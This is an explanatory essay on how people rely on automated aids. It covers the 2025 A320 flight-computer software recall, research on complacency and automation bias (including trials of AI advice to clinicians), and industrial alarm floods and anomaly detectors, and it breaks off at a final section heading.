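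On 28 November 2025, Airbus told airlines to act before each affected aircraft's next flight. The fault was in the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Airbus' bulletin, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), states that one ELAC model running software version L104 was vulnerable to solar flares and in the worst case could move the elevators hard enough to overstress the airframe. Earlier versions were not affected, so the remedy was to go back to the previous one, L103+. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft. The suspect update was supposed to help protect the aircraft against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

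The suspected mechanism is a bit flip. A computer stores data as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and a high-energy particle passing through a chip can change one to the other. Software can guard against this, as Dewi Daniels describes in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). On the landing gear of the larger Airbus A380, Daniels and colleagues stored three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from another. Another defence is to have three computers do the same calculation and use the majority result. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function without enough of this protection, but calls that a guess.

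Whether a particle caused the JetBlue incident is still uncertain. Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all but a bit flip, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun. The article disputes Airbus's public explanation of "intense solar radiation", because no solar particle storm was under way that day, and describes a cosmic ray from outside the solar system as more likely. According to a preliminary American account in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, the drop probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to another. Passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which makes the computer, cite that account against the radiation theory, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers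 Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The two explanations may be compatible, since a corrupted computer might have prompted the switch.

The American investigation was still open in May 2026. In July the European regulator, EASA, replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still describes an ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation.

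### Are deterministic faults easier to repair?

After a failure, the best argument for deterministic controls is that engineers can reproduce it. If they feed the A330's original filter two short spikes with the spacing that triggered the failure, they will get the same false angle every time. They can then step through the calculation, find the rule that let the second spike through, and change it. Airbus redesigned the algorithm for the whole fleet, and the ATSB said people could be confident that "the same type of accident will not reoccur".

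Repeatability also makes the repair easy to confirm. The accident happened only once in 28 million flight hours, so waiting to see whether it recurred would have shown almost nothing. Running the same spikes through the new algorithm takes minutes, and one run shows whether it handles that exact pattern. If a tool failed at random on one in a thousand runs with the same input, an engineer would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a repair had lowered that rate.

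A developer who controls the random seed and the numerical set-up can replay a language model's mistake too. Fixing it is harder, because the model usually has no equivalent of the 1.2-second rule to find and edit. Retraining the model or rewording its instructions may fix the mistake but can also change answers that were right before.

In the Qantas case, investigators could explain only the deterministic part of the failure. They never established what made the unit send spikes, and attributed them to some rare "internal or external trigger event". The same type of unit had failed this way three times, including on Flight 72. Airbus could still prevent another pitch-down of that kind by making the flight control computers handle the spikes safely, whatever had caused them.

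The A320 case is a harder test because, if a particle did strike the computer, chance decided when it struck and which bit it flipped. The software is still deterministic, since the flip changes the program's internal state from outside and the program then follows its usual rules from the corrupted value. How much harm follows depends on the design, which would explain how one software version could be vulnerable when its predecessor was not. Engineers can study this by flipping bits in a test computer and recording what happens.

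But they can't replay Flight 1230 itself unless they know which bit changed, and a flipped bit may leave no trace. Airbus reached its explanation by ruling out others, which is weaker evidence than reproducing the event. So determinism helped less with this diagnosis than with that of Flight 72.

The repair was still fast. Airbus estimated three hours of work per aircraft. CTV News' *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* reported, citing industry sources, that reverting to the earlier software would be enough for about two-thirds of them. By 1 December, three days after the bulletin, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the repair. This speed was possible mostly because Airbus had an earlier version with a good service record and a regulator could ground any aircraft without it. A company can also restore an earlier version of a language model if it has kept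 one and knows how well it performed. Reverting also gives up the newer version's improvements, which for the A320 meant losing whatever protection L104 had added.

Software updates can introduce faults as well as remove them. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, wrote in the System Safety mailing list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". Because every copy of a program is identical, an airline that updates its whole fleet also puts any new flaw on every aircraft. Language models share this problem when many users depend on the same version.

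A fault that is easy to repair can go unrepaired. Boeing was still preparing its software change when the second 737 MAX crashed, more than four months after the first. At the Buncefield fuel depot, the faults were simple enough to understand without replaying the events. But according to the regulators' report, the tank's gauge had stuck 14 times in the three and a half months before the explosion, and the depot had kept relying on it to fill the tank. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board later recommended stronger overfill protection across the industry in *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007).

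## Why people over-rely on aids that sometimes fail

People often keep relying on an automated aid after it has failed, as the staff at Buncefield did with their gauge. Even experienced and conscientious people do this, so carelessness doesn't fully explain it. Much of the research on the causes starts from a five-page paper about control rooms by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London.

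### The job that automation leaves

Designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this leaves operators with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

People struggle to keep watching a display where very little happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on one for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

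Even an attentive operator may be unable to tell whether the automation is right. Bainbridge called monitoring it an "impossible task". Companies install control computers to make decisions faster than a person can and to take more into account, so nobody can check those decisions as the computer makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it may be too poor to assess them.

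Operators who rarely control a plant by hand lose the skill they need to take over from automation. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Somebody who has spent years watching a computer do the job may handle the plant like a beginner. They will probably have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running. They will also know less about the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

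Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The automation that fails least may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice at running it by hand.

Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a tank leaks slowly, a controller that keeps opening the inlet a little further will hold the level steady until the inlet is fully open. The level will then start to drop, but by that time the leak may be too large to manage. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" for this reason.

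These problems arise whenever a machine does the routine work and a person occasionally has to step in, whether the machine is probabilistic or deterministic. A company that swaps an AI tool for a deterministic one will still have them.

### Complacency

Complacency means monitoring an automated aid less than its failure rate warrants. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance.

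Forty people used a desktop flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They manually kept a marker on target and managed the fuel while also monitoring the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Automation was supposed to detect the malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed at either 88% or a little over half. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

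Participants caught 33% of the malfunctions their automation missed when its reliability was constant, and 82% when its reliability varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. If people using the 88% automation caught a third of its misses, about 8% of all malfunctions got past both the machine and the person. The varying automation caught only about 70% on average, but its users caught most of the rest, so only about 5% got past both. The less reliable automation gave the better combined result. (This assumes that the 33% figure, which covers both constant groups, also holds for the 88% group alone.)

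In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the automation. They caught nearly every failure, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy to see for anyone watching, but people with two other tasks apparently looked elsewhere once the automation seemed steady. This differs from the vigilance problem, in which someone with nothing else to do loses concentration because so little happens.

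The automation in these experiments failed many times an hour, whereas a real autopilot may go for years without a serious fault. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman therefore ran a follow-up, published in 1996, in which the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing this failure than people without automation were at noticing an engine malfunction. They were also more likely to notice it when it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only had to monitor the same display did equally well early and late. A group watching a much simpler display did worse late in the session, as the vigilance research predicts.

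Neville Moray, who studied how operators supervise machines, later objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Even an operator who divides attention perfectly among three tasks will sometimes be looking at another task when a failure happens. His objection is fair for any single miss, but participants with the same three tasks caught far more failures when reliability varied, so the workload alone did not make the misses unavoidable.

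Letting people do the task themselves from time to time is a better remedy than deliberately making an aid erratic. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raised its failure rate, and suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested a version of this in 1996 and found that people monitored the automation better after doing the task by hand for ten minutes.

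### Following wrong advice

Many aids give advice as well as doing work, and people can rely on the advice too much. Automation bias means following an aid's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it (an error of omission).

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. Students flew a simplified flight simulator and had to respond to events that appeared on its gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

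Users of the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students who had only the gauges missed 3% of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, its users followed the recommendation 65% of the time. They had the correct information in front of them and knew which source to believe if the two disagreed, but many apparently didn't look at the gauges.

Professional pilots made similar errors. In a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published in 1998, a message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Nearly all the pilots who got this message shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire, though there had been none.

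Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that automation bias affects both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. But some measures can reduce it. In another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people made fewer errors when they expected to account for the accuracy of their decisions.

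### When an aid is worse than none

A bad aid would lower people's performance to its own level if they followed every recommendation, but it would only waste their time if they could always tell when it was wrong. Real users are somewhere in between, so there should be some level of reliability at which an aid starts to be worth having.

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 20 studies of aids that diagnose or warn of a problem to estimate how reliable an aid must be to help. They plotted each aid's benefit against its reliability and fitted a line, which crossed zero at about 70%. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, presumably because busy people relied on the aid even when they knew it was unreliable.

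Other researchers often quote the 70% figure as a rule, but its standard error was 14 percentage points, which on the usual assumptions gives a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 97%. Depending on the job, an aid that is right 60% of the time could be worth having, and one that is right 85% of the time could be harmful. An aid's value also depends on the type of error, because false alarms and missed problems affect people differently.

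Access to the raw data can lower the threshold. An operator who sees only a warning light has no other evidence for deciding how to respond. If the operator can also see the temperature and pressure, even a doubtful warning is useful as a prompt to check them. In some experiments, people who could see the raw data benefited from aids that were less than 70% reliable.

A recent medical experiment fits this pattern. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They did this first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The AI detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the rest. The experts' average error still fell, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. With a ten-second countdown, it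 fell from 15.3 to 12.2. The experts could see both the tissue and the AI's estimate, so they could give the estimate less weight when it looked wrong. Since all of them worked unaided first, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### Do predictable errors help?

The complacency experiment seems to count against predictable tools, because people monitored the automation better when its reliability changed. Two other experiments seem to favor predictable tools.

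In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray had people run a simulated milk-pasteurising plant, where they could control the pumps by hand or leave them on automatic. According to a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, a small but varying error in an automatic pump reduced trust more than a larger constant one. A constant error is easy to work around. If a pump always delivers 10% too little, the operator can ask for 11% more.

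In the second experiment, reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), people doing a simplified decision task chose whether to accept or override an AI system's recommendations. The AI's "error boundary" separated the cases it got right from those it got wrong. The researchers varied how simple this boundary was, whether the AI always or only sometimes failed on the wrong side of it, and how many features each case had. People found it easier to learn when to trust the AI if the boundary was simple and the AI always failed beyond it.

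| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation, 1993 | Whether the automation's reliability stayed constant over time | How many of its failures people noticed |
| Pasteurising plant, 1996 | The size of a pump's error and whether it stayed constant | How much people trusted and used the automation |
| Decision task, 2019 | How simple and how consistent the pattern of errors was | How well the person and the AI did together |

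The results are compatible. Participants in the flight simulation could learn roughly how often automation of constant reliability would miss a malfunction, but not which malfunctions it would miss. They had to watch it all the time to catch its failures, but its steady performance gave them little reason to. In the 2019 task, people could learn which kinds of cases produced errors, so they needed to be careful only in those cases.

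An office that has noticed its tool fails only on foreign-currency invoices can trust it with the rest. A partial pattern helps too. Suppose an aid misreads 20 forms in 100, and all the errors are on the 40 handwritten ones. A clerk who knows this has to check only those 40, but would have to check all 100 if the errors were scattered at random.

Muir and Moray's pasteurising experiment also supports the complacency result, because the more operators trusted the automation, the more they used it and the less they monitored it. If a constant error does less damage to trust, it should also lead to less monitoring. That is fine while the error stays constant, but the operator will be slow to notice when it changes.

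This evidence has weaknesses. The catalogue page for the 1996 study, FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, lists one attempt to replicate it, published in 2021, as failed. The students in that attempt based their trust mainly on how dependable the automation seemed, whereas the original theory gave faith a larger role. They also used automatic control more than the original operators had. The two studies disagreed mostly about how trust develops, which does not directly contradict the finding about constant and varying errors. The 2019 task was artificial, and its error patterns were far simpler than a real tool's would be. Researchers have still done little to compare patterns of AI errors, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026).

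Making a tool deterministic doesn't guarantee that people can learn when it will fail. The autopilot's capture mode follows exact rules, but about half of the pilots Mauro and colleagues questioned could not explain it correctly. A deterministic tool whose failures follow a complicated pattern could therefore be the worst case for monitoring, because it works consistently enough to seem trustworthy but its users can't tell where it will fail. An update can also make the tool fail on cases its users have learned not to check.

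### Why more automation can make failures worse

Tools differ in how much of a task they take over. In a hospital, software might draw attention to unusual readings, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or operate the pump that delivers the drug, with each step leaving the doctor less to do.

Across 18 experiments that compared higher and lower degrees of automation, more automation generally improved performance as long as it worked. When it failed and people had to do the task themselves, those who had used more of it generally did worse. Kendall's tau, which is +1 if performance always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls, averaged +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 after a failure. People with more automation also tended to know less about what was going on (average tau −0.29).

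The trade-off seemed sharpest when the automation began to choose what to do. In six of the experiments, the less automated version only gathered or analysed information, while the more automated one also selected an action. In these six, the averages were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. This is probably because people have to understand the situation to choose an action, and they lose that understanding when they only approve a choice. But only two of the six experiments tested a breakdown, so the second average is weak evidence. In addition, most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and the averages don't show how large the gains and losses were.

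If the pattern holds, what a tool does matters more than whether it is deterministic. A fixed rule that issues refunds by itself removes the clerk from the work as much as an AI agent that does the same. An AI tool that summarises the complaint and leaves the decision to the clerk would keep the clerk practised at making decisions, though a bad summary could still mislead them.

### Trials with AI advice

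Most of the experiments so far used simple automation, often with students. Researchers have since tested AI advice on doctors and nurses and found that wrong advice can do a lot of damage.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

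The physicians who got sound recommendations in all six cases scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got flawed ones in three of the six scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the adjusted loss on those was about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

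An earlier experiment with radiologists, which also had no condition without AI, compared the same people's accuracy with correct and incorrect suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The gap was smaller but still large for very experienced radiologists, at 82.3% and 45.5%. There was no real AI, and the researchers chose the errors, so these figures don't show how often a real system would mislead radiologists.

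Wrong advice can mislead people even on decisions they find easy. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. With the most accurate AI predictions, they did 53% to 67% better than without AI. With the most misleading predictions, they did 96% to 120% worse. Participants followed the AI's bad predictions even on cases that unaided participants handled easily. Nearly all the participants were students, so practising nurses might have resisted more.

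People in these experiments often could not tell when the advice was wrong, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians got 62.5% of diagnoses right when the AI's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the same pattern. People may also accept advice they doubt. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

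The pathology experiment used a working AI system that made its own errors, so it is a better guide to practice than trials in which researchers planted mistakes. The experts made 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample with the AI's help. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum share needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 cases, an expert switched sides to agree with the AI. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

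Rosbach and colleagues report this as an automation bias rate of 7% (38 out of 560). But in many of the 560 cases this error was impossible, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. When a correct expert did face a wrong AI, the chance of giving in must have been higher than 7%. With the AI, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average, but at the 25% line they lost nine more correct judgements than they gained by switching to agree with it. An AI tool can therefore improve estimates on average while making a particular decision worse.

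Time pressure did not make these 38 errors more frequent, since 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. It may have made them larger, as they averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Experts with more years of experience gave the AI's estimates less weight.

Doctors can also rely too little on AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. A later trial with a different task found a modest improvement. Küper and colleagues found in 2025 that 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgement and followed correct AI advice more than incorrect advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies. Ten described over-reliance or a related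 bias, while others found that clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the tools. Telling everybody to trust AI less would therefore reduce some errors and increase others.

A more promising approach is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found that this helped trainee teachers in a randomised experiment. However, it takes longer, and people often use the tool to save time.

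That problem is greater with AI agents, which may take dozens of steps before anybody looks at the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problems Bainbridge described also affect people who supervise agents. An agent that keeps asking for permission can produce "approval fatigue", in which its user stops paying close attention to the requests. Developers who supervise coding agents may assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. As they write less code themselves, they also find it harder to fix what the agent has written. The paper reports no experiment, and much of its evidence comes from developers' accounts and from research on other kinds of AI tools. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and reserve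 work that keeps their skills in use, which is close to what Bainbridge recommended for control rooms.

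## False alarms and alarm floods in control rooms

Approval fatigue has an older counterpart in control rooms, where operators stop responding to alarms that sound too often. Most of these alarms, like the ones at Buncefield, are simple and deterministic, sounding when a reading passes a set limit. Each is easy to understand, but a few hundred sounding together can overwhelm an operator.

### Misses and false alarms

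Alarms detect hazards from imperfect measurements. Suppose the bearings of healthy pumps run at 60°C on average and those of failing pumps at 75°C, and that readings in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5°C. An alarm set at 70°C will miss about 16% of the failing pumps and sound for about 2% of the healthy ones. Lowering the threshold to 65°C swaps those percentages. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and reducing both requires a better measurement.

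Designers usually choose a low threshold, because a missed hazard tends to cost more than a false alarm. But hazards are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 intervals, and a detector catches 99% of hazards and sounds in 1% of safe intervals. Over 100,000 intervals, it will sound for 99 of the 100 hazards and for 999 of the 99,900 safe intervals. The share of its alarms that are true is

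$$\frac{99}{99 + 999} \approx 9\%.$$

An operator who assumed every alarm was false would be right ten times out of eleven, but would ignore every hazard the detector caught. Catching the 1% of hazards it misses would barely change the share of alarms that are real, which is about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished between *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and *reliance*, which is assuming that all is well while it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because operators come to doubt the alarm. If the alarm misses real problems, that should mainly reduce reliance, and operators will keep checking the instruments themselves. Too much reliance is the complacency described in the previous section.

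*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) compared two thresholds for a cockpit alert. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while they watched a display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. The alert was right about 75% of the time. For every 80 aircraft, one threshold produced 10 misses and 10 false alarms, and the other produced 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Twelve pilots used each threshold.

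The pilots whose alarm was set to give more false alarms did better. They scored 3.38 at telling conflicts from safe passes, against 1.89 for the other group. For someone as likely to miss a conflict as to mistake a safe pass for one, those scores correspond to judging about 95% and 83% of aircraft correctly. The first group's tracking error was also about 11% lower, which fits Meyer's account, since pilots who trust the system when no alarm sounds can spend more time on tracking. However, they were about a second slower to respond in some conditions, a mild cry-wolf effect.

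Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain in accuracy. They also warned against setting the threshold much lower. About half of the aircraft in their experiment were on a conflicting course, so around 70% of the alerts were true even at the lower threshold. Real hazards are much rarer, and people may respond very differently to an alert that is right 9% of the time.

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch gauges for system failures. One group had no alert, one had a perfect alert, and two had alerts that were 60% reliable. Over ten failures, one of these alerts missed one and gave three false alarms, while the other missed three and gave one false alarm.

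| Alert | Failures caught when busy | Delay before looking at the gauges when busy | Share of looking time spent on the gauges when less busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 19 seconds | 13.0% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.5 seconds | 5.7% |
| Imperfect, with more false alarms than misses | 42% | 16 seconds | 11.3% |
| Imperfect, with more misses than false alarms | 58% | 4 seconds | 18.6% |

The delays measure compliance with the alert. Pilots whose alert rarely gave false alarms looked at the gauges within seconds when it sounded, even though it missed some failures. Pilots used to false alarms took almost as long to look as those with no alert. The last column measures reliance on the alert, since pilots who expected misses kept checking the gauges. When the pilots were busy, both imperfect alerts were worse than none, as one might expect of aids below Wickens and Dixon's estimated threshold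 of roughly 70% reliability.

Differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. The drone pilots were much busier, their alert was less reliable, and the researchers had told them which error to expect. Neither experiment supports a general rule that false alarms are better or worse than misses.

An alert could also distinguish probable hazards from possible ones, so that operators know which to check first. Wickens and Colcombe tested this with a middle "maybe" level and found no overall benefit. In *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, Swanson (2010) reviews other studies and finds mixed evidence. In one driving simulation, for example, people drove better when the loudness of a warning matched the urgency of the danger.

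### How alarms flood

In an alarm flood, most of the alarms may be accurate. If a pump stops, flow and pressure downstream fall, the vessel feeding the pump fills up and the vessel it supplies runs low. Each change can cross a limit and set off its own alarm, and the disturbance can spread to other equipment. Every alarm works as designed, but the operator gets dozens of messages about one fault. A reading that hovers around its limit can add to the flood by setting off the same alarm repeatedly.

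On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind. A panel light went out when the control system signaled the valve to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

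Fifteen years later, misleading indications and too many alarms also contributed to an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. An electrical storm disturbed the plant on the morning of 24 July 1994. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes a control valve that was shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not drain out, so it overfilled the vessel and eventually reached a flare line, a pipe meant to carry waste gas to be burned. The line broke about five hours after the disturbance began, and roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

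In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Just reading them would have taken all their time. The control screens gave no overview of the process, so the operators could not easily see that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. HSE found that the number of alarms made their response less effective. It also criticised the decision to keep the unit running when it should have shut down.

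Alarm floods still happen, as at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, where a fire killed two employees on 20 September 2022. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reported that operators had received 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire (*U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*). AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, reported a peak of 281 alarms in ten minutes. The CSB concluded that the alarms contributed to delays and errors.

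### Limits on alarm rates

Two documents guide how companies manage alarms. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published the first, Publication 191, in 1999, and its latest edition is the fourth, *Alarm Systems* (2024). The second is ISA-18.2, a US standard from 2009. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both. It says an alarm should indicate a problem that requires the operator to act, and it defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, such as more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

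According to ABB, which sells control systems, EEMUA's guide calls for less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady running and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, another supplier, publishes a typical set of targets for each operator, along with the levels at which a company should step in:

| Measure | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | More than 3 |
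| Share of time in flood | Less than 1% | More than 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | More than 15% |

A monthly average can hide an alarm flood. Suppose an operator gets one alarm every ten minutes for a 30-day month, except for 12 hours in which 3,712 arrive, as happened at Toledo. The average for the month is about 1.8 alarms per ten minutes, which meets the target for the average rate. The flood lasts for 1.7% of the month, which misses the target for time in flood but is well below the level for action. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* therefore asks the Toledo refinery to stop judging its alarms by a single monthly average and to analyse each flood.

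Engineers can reduce floods by deleting alarms that require no action, or by suppressing those that follow from another alarm. They can also set an alarm to sound at one level and clear at a slightly lower one, just as a thermostat turns heating on and off at slightly different temperatures. But every suppression rule is fixed, and could hide an important alarm in a situation its author didn't foresee.

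### AI anomaly detectors

An AI anomaly detector learns a plant's normal operation from its records and scores new readings by how much they differ. It can react when a pressure and a flow stop moving together, even if both are within their limits. Someone still has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm, so it has the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on recorded data from a sodium test loop with 143 measurement channels and on data from a simulated chemical plant. He altered the data to imitate cyberattacks and counted how many altered readings each detector flagged. A detector that checks every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% means about 29.

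EEMUA's limit of one alarm per ten minutes allows 144 a day from all sources. One detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would use up a fifth of that, and 50 detectors with a 0.1% rate would use up all of it. Where real attacks are rare, nearly every alarm will also be false. If a plant suffers one attack a year, a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate will produce about 1,050 false alarms for each attack, even if it never misses one.

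At the 0.1% rate, the better of the two neural networks flagged more than 10% of the altered readings at the real facility for only four of the nine kinds of attack. The best of the classical methods, which are mostly older statistical techniques, flagged essentially all of the altered readings for seven. Success in simulation did not reliably predict success at the real facility. An artificial oscillation in the flow could be fully detected in simulation, but no method flagged more than 6% of it at the real facility. No detector caught an attack that replayed old readings in place of live ones.

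Blakely also tested a conventional limit alarm. It gave no false alarms but missed nearly everything, partly because he had designed most of the attacks to stay within the limits. The lack of false alarms doesn't show that limit alarms avoid floods, because the facility ran steadily for almost the whole record, with no start-ups, shutdowns or periods of trouble. The detectors' false-alarm rates are also uncertain and could be higher in live use, because he set their thresholds using data from their training.

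A perfectly repeatable detector can still have a serious blind spot. One of the classical methods gave the same results whatever random seed Blakely used. It measured how quickly readings change, so it rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, whose readings always vary a little. It would probably have done badly with the stuck gauge at Buncefield. Another method, which compared the readings' levels, caught the frozen sensors easily.

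*What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 detectors on 25 years of data from a French nuclear site, where leaves and other debris can clog the cooling-water filters and force a reactor to shut down automatically. Most of the detectors caught the obvious clusters of clogging, but few caught the isolated events. Many also raised the same false alarms. Two of these coincided with planned reactor shutdowns, so the detectors had correctly found something unusual, but it was not a hazard. EDF, which runs the site, had not put any of the detectors into operation.

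Methods that reduce false alarms can also miss real problems. The detector in *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) waits for sustained evidence before it raises an alarm. On data from an industrial test rig, it gave few false alarms but caught only 57% of events on average, and later. Another EDF system, described in *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026), checks forecasts of electricity production and emails experts a short daily list of the most abnormal ones. The short list limits their workload however many anomalies there are, but they won't see a real problem that ranks just below the cut-off. That may be acceptable in a daily review of forecasts, but not in a control room when a vessel will overflow in ten minutes.

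### Would AI detectors flood too?

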